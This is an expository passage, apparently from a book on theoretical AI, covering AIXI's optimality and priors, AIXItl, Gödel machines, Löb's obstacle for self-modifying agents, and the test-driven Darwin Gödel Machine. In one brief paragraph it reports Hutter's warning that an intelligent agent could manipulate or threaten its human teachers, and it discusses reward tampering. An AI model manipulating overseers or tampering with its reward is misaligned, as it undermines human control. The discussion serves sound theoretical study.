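Hutter thought the only significant arbitrary element was the last step, m. Later versions of AIXI usually discount rewards instead of fixing a last step. The formula also depends on the choice of universal computer, which he expected to matter only slightly.

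### What Hutter could prove

Hutter presented the paper's main claim, that AIXI is "universally optimal", as an expectation, not a theorem. He also explained why the limit on a predictor's mistakes doesn't carry over to agents. One reason is traps, such as the fatal door in the previous section. Another is that after a mistake, an agent learns only that its action was wrong, while a predictor sees the correct answer. Suppose an agent has 2²⁰ actions, about a million, and only one of them ever earns a reward. For any agent, there is an environment of this kind in which it fails 1,048,575 times before it finds the right action. A program for that environment needs only about 20 bits to specify the action, plus a short fixed part, and a predictor would make at most about as many mistakes as the program has bits.

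Hutter proved that AIXI's predictions about the results of its own actions converge to the true probabilities. He also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

Another theorem covers agents that use AIXI's formula with a prior over a smaller class of environments. Such an agent eventually earns the best possible average reward in every environment of the class if some single policy can do so. This condition holds for MDPs in which every state stays reachable, but not for the class of all computable environments, because some of them contain traps.

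In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned AIXI's formula into a measure of intelligence. The *Legg-Hutter intelligence* of a policy is its value averaged over all computable environments, with a weight of 2^(−K) for an environment whose shortest program has K bits. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, because its formula maximises the same kind of average.

All these results concern reward, which may differ from what the designer wanted. Hutter warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent could raise its reward by manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He thought AIXI would probably not tamper directly with its reward signal, because tampering is unlikely to help it survive in the long term. That argument seems weak, because survival matters in the formula only if it brings more reward.

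Cole Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced the sum of rewards with a general utility function over histories. This raises the question of how to value programs that stop producing output, and so predict only the beginning of a history. Theorists sometimes treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is equally natural to treat it as complete ignorance about what happens next.

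### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, which means that some of Hutter's earlier theorems guarantee little.

If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two policies must choose different actions after some history. This is true for any π, even "always do nothing". We can then construct an environment that first reproduces this history. If the agent's next action is the one π would take, it gets a reward of 1 at every later step, and otherwise it gets 0 forever. This environment is computable because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. The rival does worse than π in this environment, so no rival can beat π everywhere.

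The environments in this proof are partially observable MDPs with finitely many states, so Pareto optimality means equally little in that much smaller class.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter also showed that the choice of universal computer can ruin AIXI. Choose any computable policy π and a small number ε. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives no reward from then on. The *dogmatic prior* is

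ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

It still gives every computable environment some probability, so it is a legitimate prior for AIXI, and some universal computer corresponds to it.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and value ranges from 0 to 1. The agent then gives a probability of about 99% to ν and 1% to the ordinary mixture. Deviating from π is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is below 0.01. The agent will therefore follow π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. For example, π might predict only every third bit correctly and so earn 1/3 per step. AIXI with this prior would never try guessing by coin toss, even though that would earn 1/2 per step on average.

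More experience doesn't help while the agent follows π, because both hypotheses assign the same probabilities to its observations, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 100 to 1. The agent could learn that the punishment doesn't exist only by deviating from π, which it never considers worthwhile.

The choice of computer matters much more for acting than for predicting. When ε = 0.01, programs for the ordinary computer need only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Switching to the dogmatic computer therefore raises the limit on a predictor's mistakes by at most 7, but it can make AIXI follow a bad policy forever.

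Legg-Hutter intelligence is therefore relative too. For any version of the measure, some AIXI with a different prior scores almost as low as possible. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores almost as high as possible under some version of the measure.

If the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps, a milder change of computer can make every policy optimal. Each program on the new computer begins with m random bits, one for each step, that determine whether the agent's two actions are swapped at that step. Every policy is then optimal because, averaged over all such programs, both actions always have the same expected results.

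One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward. It predicts sequences well whatever its prior, because a long punishment can't deter it. Leike and Hutter also mention that agents eventually become optimal if their prior covers only MDPs in which every state is reachable and their planning horizon keeps growing.

Leike and Hutter agree that the computers that produce dogmatic priors are unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one, so these priors can't be dismissed on the grounds that nobody would choose them on purpose. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the method gives no stable ranking. Requiring short translators to and from a standard computer wouldn't rule out the dogmatic prior either if π is simple, and someone would still have to choose the standard. The theorems don't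 show that AIXI would misbehave on an ordinary computer, but no known result rules it out. *From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI as an upper limit on intelligence, and that limit also depends on the prior.

### Optimal in the long run

A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in a class, the gap between its value and the best value still available shrinks to zero. This criterion doesn't depend on a prior. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails it for the class of all computable environments, whatever universal prior it uses.

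In Orseau's example, a familiar action earns 1/2 per step, and another leads through a long stretch with no reward. AIXI may try the stretch several times, but eventually the possible gain no longer justifies the reward lost along the way, and it stops for good. A second environment is identical up to that moment, but afterwards the stretch leads to a reward of 1 per step. AIXI never finds this out, so its value stays 1/2 below the best value for ever.

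An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore never stop exploring. Each exploration must last for an *effective horizon*, the number of steps that contain nearly all of the discounted future reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, 99% of that reward comes in the next 90 steps. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can make the gap shrink to zero in every computable environment, because the agent does worse than the optimal policy each time it explores without finding anything better. A weaker goal is for the *average* gap over the agent's lifetime to shrink to zero. Lattimore's agent BayesExp achieves this by exploring in bursts, if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

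Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a randomising agent's expected gap also shrinks to zero in every environment to which the prior gives any probability. The agent uses Thompson sampling, as Kosoy's did, but has no adviser, and it draws a new environment after each effective horizon.

The reason is that the agent tends to find out when it has made a bad draw. If it draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it earns less than expected and assigns that environment a lower probability. If it draws one that predicts too little, it may learn nothing at first. But it eventually draws an environment whose best policy is also good in the real one, earns more than the pessimistic environment predicted was possible, and so learns that the pessimistic environment was wrong. Good draws keep occurring because the true environment always has some probability.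 The agent also escapes a dogmatic prior this way, because it will eventually draw an environment without the punishment.

Asymptotic optimality doesn't limit regret, because an agent in a trap has no better option left and so counts as optimal. Leike therefore adds a condition called *recoverability*. In a recoverable environment, if one agent always acts optimally and another behaves as badly as possible for t − 1 steps before acting optimally, the difference between their expected values from step t onward shrinks to zero as t grows.

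This depends on discounting as well as on the environment. Suppose one room in the ring of 20 rooms from the previous section gives a reward of 1 per step and the others give none. A robot on the opposite side needs ten steps to get there. With a discount factor of 0.95, it loses 40% of the total value during those ten steps, no matter how long it has been running, so the ring isn't recoverable. Leike also considers discounting the reward at step t by e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the agent more patient over time. The robot then loses about 5% of the value if it starts the same trip after 10,000 steps, and 0.5% if it starts after a million.

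Leike proved that an asymptotically optimal agent of this kind has *sublinear* regret in any recoverable environment, meaning that its regret per step tends to zero. The result requires that the discount weights are always positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling is an agent of this kind, so under these conditions it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment to which its prior assigns positive probability.

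However, this guarantee is asymptotic, and Leike acknowledges that the agent could be lazy for any finite number of steps. Thompson sampling can also be wasteful early on. Suppose one slot machine is known to pay 0.99 per pull, and one of a hundred others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over a hundred pulls, an agent that always uses the known machine loses 1 point compared with always using the best one. Thompson sampling tries on average fifty of the others before it finds the best one, and loses about fifty points. Like the low-regret algorithms Kosoy described, an asymptotically optimal agent also has to enter every trap.

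### How uncomputable AIXI is

Hutter's 2003 paper in effect treats AIXI's choice of action as limit computable. Leike disagrees, because two actions can have exactly the same value. A program that approximates AIXI keeps improving its estimates of both actions' values. Its choice eventually settles if one action is better, but if the two are tied, the estimates may keep overtaking each other and the choice may keep changing forever.

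Leike concludes that AIXI is not limit computable. His table of results lists a weaker lower bound for AIXI itself: choosing its action is at least as hard as the halting problem. The halting problem is limit computable, so that bound alone does not settle whether AIXI is. The table's stronger bound concerns optimal agents for certain environments whose probabilities a program can approximate only from below.

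An ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable. A program can keep refining its estimates of each action's value and change its answer only when another action appears better by more than, say, ε/2. Once the estimates are accurate enough, the program stops switching, and the value of its final action is within ε of the best.

Ties between actions make an exactly optimal policy harder to compute, even when the agent knows its environment and a program can compute all the probabilities. With discounted rewards, an ε-optimal policy is computable in this case, but Leike shows only that an exactly optimal one is limit computable.

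### Agents that meet agents like themselves

AIXI considers only environments that a program can simulate. No program can simulate AIXI itself, so if two AIXIs play a game against each other, neither one's hypotheses include its opponent, and the theorem about convergence to the true probabilities doesn't apply. Game theorists call this the *grain of truth* problem. To solve it, the agents need a class of hypotheses that includes the agents that reason about that class.

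Leike's solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an idea from Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano. The oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", and the program may itself consult the oracle. A program could therefore ask about its own output and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, suppose a program asks whether it outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

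With such an oracle, an agent that plans optimally against all oracle-using programs is itself an oracle-using program, so the class it plans against includes agents like itself. Leike constructed a limit-computable oracle and proved that agents using Thompson sampling over this class converge to ε-Nash equilibria in unknown computable environments with several agents. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) extended this work to a class that includes all computable strategies and the optimal responses to every reasonable prior over the class.

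Other researchers have modified the agent to predict its own behaviour. *Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns these predictions and picks the action that would be best if it then behaved as predicted, instead of planning every future action. Under certain assumptions, its value converges to AIXI's. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2025) let an agent predict its own actions together with its percepts, so it treats itself as part of the world it is uncertain about. Two agents that run similar algorithms can then each treat their own choices as evidence about the other's, which allows new forms of cooperation.

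### Strong predictors that nobody can prove strong

A designer who gives up on AIXI could look for a computable program that provably learns well. Legg showed in 2006 that this approach has a limit even for prediction. A predictor is *n-strong* if it eventually stops making mistakes on every computable sequence of complexity at most n. Computable n-strong predictors exist for every n.

But a strong predictor can't be simple. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence whose every bit is the opposite of the one predicted. A program for this sequence only has to run the predictor and flip each prediction, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. An n-strong predictor must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more.

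If a formal theory could prove that a particular predictor is n-strong for n = 1,000,000, a short program could search the theory's proofs until it found this one, and then print the predictor. The program needs only a description of the theory, the instructions for the search, and about 20 bits for the number n. If these come to much less than a million bits, the predictor has a short description, which contradicts its being that strong. So every consistent formal theory has a level of strength beyond which it can't prove any particular predictor strong, although such predictors exist. Adding axioms raises this level but doesn't remove it.

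### AIXItl

Hutter's computable agent, AIXItl, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most time t per cycle, where a cycle is one action and one percept. He first considered limiting the environments in AIXI's prior instead, but the resulting agent would be guaranteed to beat only planners that search every possible future. A chess program that plays that way within a reasonable time is very weak.

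AIXItl compares complete agent programs. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and a number w, its claimed value. The claim is an estimate of the total reward the program will collect from then on, averaged over Solomonoff's prior. A bad program could simply output an enormous number, so AIXItl accepts only programs that provably never overstate their value, after any history. It works as follows:

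1. Generate every string of l_P bits, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates its value.
2. Discard the programs longer than l.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for time t. If a program hasn't finished by then, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, observe the result, and return to step 3.

Some programs are easy to verify. For example, a program may try to prove a lower bound on its own value in each cycle and claim a value of 0 whenever it fails to do so. Verifying it then only requires a proof that it works this way.

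Each cycle takes time of order t × 2ˡ. If t is a millisecond, each action takes about twelve days when program length is limited to 30 bits, and about 4 × 10¹⁹ years when the limit is 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters. The search for proofs happens only once but takes time of order l_P² × 2 to the power l_P. Hutter expects it to take far longer than all the later cycles, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

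Hutter's theorem compares AIXItl with every program that has at most l bits, takes at most time t per cycle, and can be proved, in at most l_P bits, never to overstate its value. After every history, AIXItl's claimed value is at least as high as that of any such program. Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than these programs.

The theorem doesn't cover programs that act well but can't be proved to have a high value. Suppose one program has a value of 90 but a provable value of only 20, while another has a value of 30, all of it provable. AIXItl follows the second program. It might therefore choose a mediocre program over a trained neural network that plays excellent chess. Hutter doubted that sophisticated programs could choose good actions without some kind of justification, but he conceded that this justification might not yield a provable estimate of value.

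Even for the rivals it covers, the theorem compares the values that programs claim, not the rewards they collect. A program that never overstates its value may still understate it. Suppose program A is worth 90 and claims 90 in this cycle but only 10 in the next, while program B is worth 20 and claims 20. AIXItl follows A for one cycle and then switches to B, so it may collect much less than A would have collected alone. Hutter mentions the related difficulty that a program may have to take over a strategy another program started, like a chess player finishing someone else's game.

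### The Gödel prior

Leike found a universal computer on which AIXItl never acts. Let q be a program that lists the consequences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and halts only if it finds a contradiction. The modified computer runs q for k steps before it carries out cycle k of any program. If q has halted, the computer outputs a claimed value of 2, which is too high because value can't exceed 1.

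If arithmetic is consistent, q never halts, and the modified computer always gives the same results as the original. But a proof that some program never overstates its value on this computer would also prove that q never halts, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that if arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. So if AIXItl's proofs use Peano arithmetic, no program passes the check, whatever the limits on length, time and proofs, and AIXItl has no program to run.

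Unlike the dogmatic prior, the *Gödel prior* doesn't change any probabilities, so AIXI itself would act exactly as before. Only the search for proofs fails. A designer could switch to a stronger system such as standard set theory, which proves that arithmetic is consistent, but the search would fail there too with a different q that looks for contradictions in set theory. This example is as contrived as the dogmatic prior, but it shows that the choice of formal system can also go wrong.

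Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated. Since ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable, an anytime algorithm can compute it, and a designer can stop that algorithm when time runs out. The algorithm needs no proofs about programs, so the Gödel prior can't disable it. With more time, its answers converge to those of ε-optimal AIXI, whereas Hutter only expected that AIXItl would converge to AIXI "in some sense". Leike adds that Hutter's general method for speeding up computations could make the simpler algorithm faster. But stopping early gives no guarantee that the current answer is good, or that the agent does better than any particular other agent. The simpler algorithm also approximates AIXI with whatever prior the designer chose, so with a dogmatic prior it would converge to the same obedience.

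## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only on proof

AIXItl checks proofs about other programs, but its own checking code never changes, however slow it is. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a machine that can rewrite all of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The design builds on two earlier methods for finding fast programs. Its most serious difficulty is that, by a theorem of logic, a machine cannot prove in general that its own proofs can be trusted.

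### Searching through every program

Nobody knows a fast method for finding the prime factors of a large number, but anyone can check an answer by multiplying. Leonid Levin showed in 1973 how to use such a check to search for an answer. *Levin search* runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, and checks every output until one is correct. If some 20-bit program finds the factors, Levin search takes at most about a million (2²⁰) times as long as running that program and checking its answer. This multiple stays the same however large the number is, and nobody needs to know which program is fast.

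Levin search needs a quick way to check answers, which many problems lack. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced checking answers with checking proofs. His algorithm starts from any correct program for a problem, however slow, and an input x. It divides its time among three processes:

- Process A (10%) goes through all possible proofs in order of length. When it finds a proof that some program solves the same problem within a stated time bound, it adds the program and the bound to a list.
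- Process B (10%) works out what each bound on the list comes to for the input x, and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
- Process C (80%) runs the best program so far for 1 step, then starts again with whichever program is best by then and runs it for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, until a program finishes.

Let p be any program that provably solves the problem within a time bound t(x). Hutter proved that his algorithm takes at most

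5 · t(x) + d · (the time needed to compute t(x)) + c

The factor of 5 comes from the restarts in process C. As with Russell and Subramanian's universal program, doubling the length of each run increases the running time by at most a factor of 4. Process C gets 80% of the time, so the overall factor is 4/0.8 = 5.

Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The school method takes about 2n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81 steps, times a constant. If there is also a program that provably needs only about n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm would match it to within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered that program.

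The overheads c and d make the algorithm useless in practice. If the shortest suitable proof has ℓ bits, c is 40 × 2^(ℓ+1), multiplied by about ℓ² for checking each candidate proof. A proof of 125 characters, at 8 bits each, has 1,000 bits. Then 40 × 2¹⁰⁰¹ is about 10³⁰³ steps, and the checking raises it to about 10³⁰⁹. Even without the checking, the steps would take about 10²⁸⁶ years at a billion per second. The constant d is 40 × 2ⁿ, where n is the combined length in bits of the program and its time bound. If n is 100, the algorithm spends up to 5 × 10³¹ times as long on the bound as the bound takes to compute.

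Hutter admitted that the constants were "tremendous" and offered the result partly as a warning against statements that ignore constants. If the same problem comes up repeatedly, the algorithm incurs c only once. Better theorem provers could also reduce c, but he didn't show by how much.

Another limit, pointed out by the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas, is that the proof system Hutter's algorithm searches can't prove the algorithm correct. Such a proof would also show that the system is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. This doesn't affect Hutter's algorithm, which never needs proofs about itself, but the Gödel machine does need them.

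### A machine that can rewrite everything

The Gödel machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. It also holds axioms about six things:

- its hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of its memory;
- the cost of each instruction and the inputs that count as rewards;
- the environment, for example that it is a Markov decision process with unknown probabilities;
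- arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings;
- its own initial code;
- its utility function, typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of its life.

The axioms about its own code aren't circular, since a program can contain the means to print itself.

Hutter's process A lists whole proofs, while Schmidhuber's searcher runs *proof techniques*, programs that write proofs. A short program can write a very long proof, for example by repeating the same argument for a million memory cells. The searcher divides its time among the techniques as Levin search does. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something it has read in the machine's memory, so it can't insert an invalid step.

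A technique also prepares a *switchprog*, a program that would rewrite some or all of the machine. The machine runs the switchprog only if it has proved a statement of the form

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

where u is the expected utility from t₁ onwards, according to the axioms. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time.

"Do not switch" includes everything the machine would do otherwise, such as finding a better rewrite later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 point per hour. One rewrite would raise this to 2 points per hour but delete the proof searcher, so switching would earn 2,000 points in total. If the present searcher will, an hour from now, find a rewrite that earns 3 points per hour, not switching would earn 1 + 999 × 3 = 2,998. The required statement is then false, and a machine with true axioms can't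 prove it. If the 2-point rewrite kept the searcher, switching would earn 2 + 999 × 3 = 2,999, and the machine should switch immediately.

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* generalises this. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The proof takes a few lines, because the option of not switching already includes every later rewrite. It also includes the time spent searching for them, so the machine avoids Conlisk's regress of deliberating about deliberation without needing a separate level of reasoning for each stage.

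The theorem doesn't guarantee that any rewrite will happen. If the machine never finds a suitable proof, it keeps its first problem solver, and the theorem still holds. In an easy case Schmidhuber gives, the machine starts with AIXItl's long set-up phase, and pressing a lever repeatedly earns the highest possible reward. A short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and press the lever. He also notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which no rewrite can be proved useful.

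The theorem also doesn't bound how long the machine takes to find a rewrite. Suppose proof techniques are written in a language with 16 instructions, and the shortest one that works is 25 instructions long. It gets 16⁻²⁵ of the searcher's time, so the search takes about 10³⁰ times as long as running the technique alone. Schmidhuber replies that the machine, unlike Hutter's fixed algorithm, can remove this slowdown by rewriting its searcher. But the original searcher has to find the first such rewrite.

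Finally, the theorem's utilities are those that follow from the axioms. If the axioms understate how often snow closes the mountain pass, the van's program may prove that it should rewrite itself to take the pass every day, and perform worse as a result. The theorem's consistency condition still holds, because axioms can be false without contradicting each other.

### Why a machine can't vouch for its own proofs

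Let T be a formal theory that includes arithmetic, and write □p for "T proves p". It would be convenient if T could prove □p → p for every statement p, or in words, "if I can prove it, it's true". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can do this only for statements it can prove anyway:

If T proves □p → p, then T proves p.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If T could prove the harmless-sounding sentence "If T proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false.

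The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "if T proves ψ, then p".

1. Suppose T proves ψ. T can check that proof, so it also proves "T proves ψ". Combining this with ψ gives a proof of p.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves □ψ → □p.
3. By assumption T proves □p → p, so it proves □ψ → p.
4. But □ψ → p is just what ψ states. So T has proved ψ and can check that it has, which gives □ψ. With step 3, this gives p.

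Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied the theorem to agents that build other agents. Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves a goal G, such as delivering the blood samples unspoiled. It could hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The agent can't work out the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will have more information or more computing power.
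2. It does know that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves G.
3. To conclude that the successor will achieve G, the agent needs to prove, for every action b, "if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G".
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about b only if it already proves that b achieves G.
5. T would therefore have to prove that every possible action achieves G, including driving the van into a river. A theory like that is no use for choosing actions.

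So the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent *tiles* if it can approve a very similar successor, which can approve another, like a tile that repeats across a floor. In the first step, the agent has to judge a successor whose actions it can't predict, which is called *Vingean reflection* after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If the agent could predict every action, it could check each one itself and wouldn't need to trust the successor's reasoning.

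The obstacle also arises for an agent that keeps running, even if it never builds a new machine. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that when an agent is part of the world, its future self is just another part of the environment. The agent therefore relies on its future self as a successor.

The Gödel machine seems to face the same problem. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is beneficial. But the searcher would keep rewriting the machine whether or not its speed doubled. Unless the machine can prove that any rewrite it proves useful is in fact useful, it can't rule out that a faster searcher would only reach a harmful rewrite sooner. The lever example avoids this problem because no later rewrite could earn more than pressing the lever does.

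### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to make each successor weaker. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉₉. But each successor can prove less than the agent before it, and the chain ends after a hundred handovers.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two constructions without this limit. In both, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength. One construction, *parametric polymorphism*, replaces the number of remaining handovers with an unspecified number κ. A participant in the discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*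 explains that no agent ever learns anything about κ, so none finds out that it must be the last. The other construction can lead to endless procrastination. If the goal is for someone to press a button eventually, each agent can prove that its successor will make sure it gets pressed, so no agent ever presses it.

*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests a more modest arrangement, in which the successor only thinks and the original agent acts. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits. The machine would then lose the ability to rewrite all of its own code, which is what distinguishes the Gödel machine from Hutter's algorithm.

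Another approach is to change the logic. Löb's proof relies on three abilities: combining "if p then q" with p to get q, believing whatever one can prove, and recognising one's own beliefs. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy include all three, and they become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like ψ. The paper presents two alternatives that avoid the obstacle. Any such logic must weaken at least one of the three abilities or restrict sentences that refer to themselves, so the agent loses some of its ability to reason about itself.

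Agents could also reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues worked out how an agent could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction, though no computer could feasibly run their system. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) took up Armstrong's observation and sketched several tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. In their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self.

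Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they respond to each observation as they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. One version of the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If utility depends only on the agent's actions and not on the code that produces them, any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and then act as if it had. The agent therefore never has a reason to prefer self-modification. But because this agent has already chosen every later action, the theorem doesn't address how an agent could trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

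A more realistic version chooses one action at a time, which can lead to a lower payoff. For example, an agent might have to press a red or a green button twice, and forget its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it first pressed green is below 1/3, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. Such an agent would benefit from a rewrite that made it always press green.

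Demski and colleagues assume that coordination problems of this kind don't arise, that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent knows which decision rule it follows. The agent then never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it can't predict its later actions. But the proof needs another strong assumption, that the agent expects at least as much from its later choice as it would if it already knew the best one. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An agent with limited computing time usually doesn't know that. They hope to replace the assumption by building on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements, but they don't yet have a tiling theorem for such an agent.

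### Agents that read each other's code

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Critch considers a one-round prisoner's dilemma whose players are programs that can read each other's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, but if someone adds a comment to one copy's code, both defect.

Critch's program, FairBot, is less fragile. It looks for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. An opponent can't exploit it unless the proof system proves something false.

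When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, both cooperate if k is large enough. Critch reports that all of the several dozen mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer or the reasoning wrong at first. Each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so one might expect both to find no proof and defect. Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". Anyone who reads the code can prove that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. This is the assumption of Löb's theorem, except for the limit on length.

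The ordinary theorem could yield a proof that is too long for FairBot to find. Critch therefore proved a version that counts characters. Let □ₙp mean "T proves p in at most n characters", and let f(k) be a limit that depends on k:

If T proves, for all k, that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The proof follows the four steps above. Most of it is a single argument that covers every k and so has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing out that number, which takes 20 binary digits when k is a million. The length of the proofs that FairBot needs therefore grows roughly like log k, which is well below the limit k when k is large enough.

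This estimate assumes that T can verify a proof with a second proof whose length is proportional to the first's. Critch thought this was reasonable for real theorem provers but didn't prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces the assumption with a proved bound that lets the second proof's length grow polynomially with the first's. This is enough because any fixed power of log k is smaller than k when k is large.

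Critch also proved that agents don't need identical programs to cooperate, so one could be written in Python and the other in C++. Any two agents cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, provided their limits are high enough and rise fast enough with the length of the opponent's code.

The same effect can produce mutual defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other when k is large, even though the program looks more generous than FairBot. If a short enough proof of defection exists, the program defects, and by the bounded theorem that implication is enough for such a proof to exist.

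These agents limit the length of the proofs they search, but trying every proof of up to k characters still takes time exponential in k, and Critch's theorem doesn't give a value for the threshold. Limiting proof length also doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle. For one fixed length, T can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable by checking every candidate, but at 1,000 bits there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates. The bounded theorem blocks a general proof that covers every length at once.

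### Replacing proof with tests

Recent systems that take their name from the Gödel machine drop the requirement of proof. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible implementation remained out of reach until agents built on powerful language models appeared. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent can change its own tools, prompts and working methods, but not the language model. The system repeats four steps:

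1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the records of its own test results, propose an improvement and write it into a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent on a few programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

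After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Two control versions did worse, one without an archive and one in which the original agent made all the changes. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

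These results date from May 2025, and the SWE-bench scores come from at most 200 tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it had audited, all chosen because models often failed them, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also reported that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The absolute scores therefore mean little. The improvement is more credible, because Zhang and colleagues compared all the agents on the same benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score.

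Choosing the best of many agents with a noisy test also exaggerates progress. The best agent scored 38% on the small sample of Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. A Gödel machine with true axioms can't make this error.

But requiring improvement at every step can also block useful changes. Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score at first. Schmidhuber's criterion would allow such a change only with a proof that it helps later. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this problem by judging an agent partly by how its whole line of descendants performs. The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't change how it maintains its archive or selects parents. Later systems such as Hyperagents can edit how they modify themselves, but they still rely on tests.

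### A limit on the chance of a bad change

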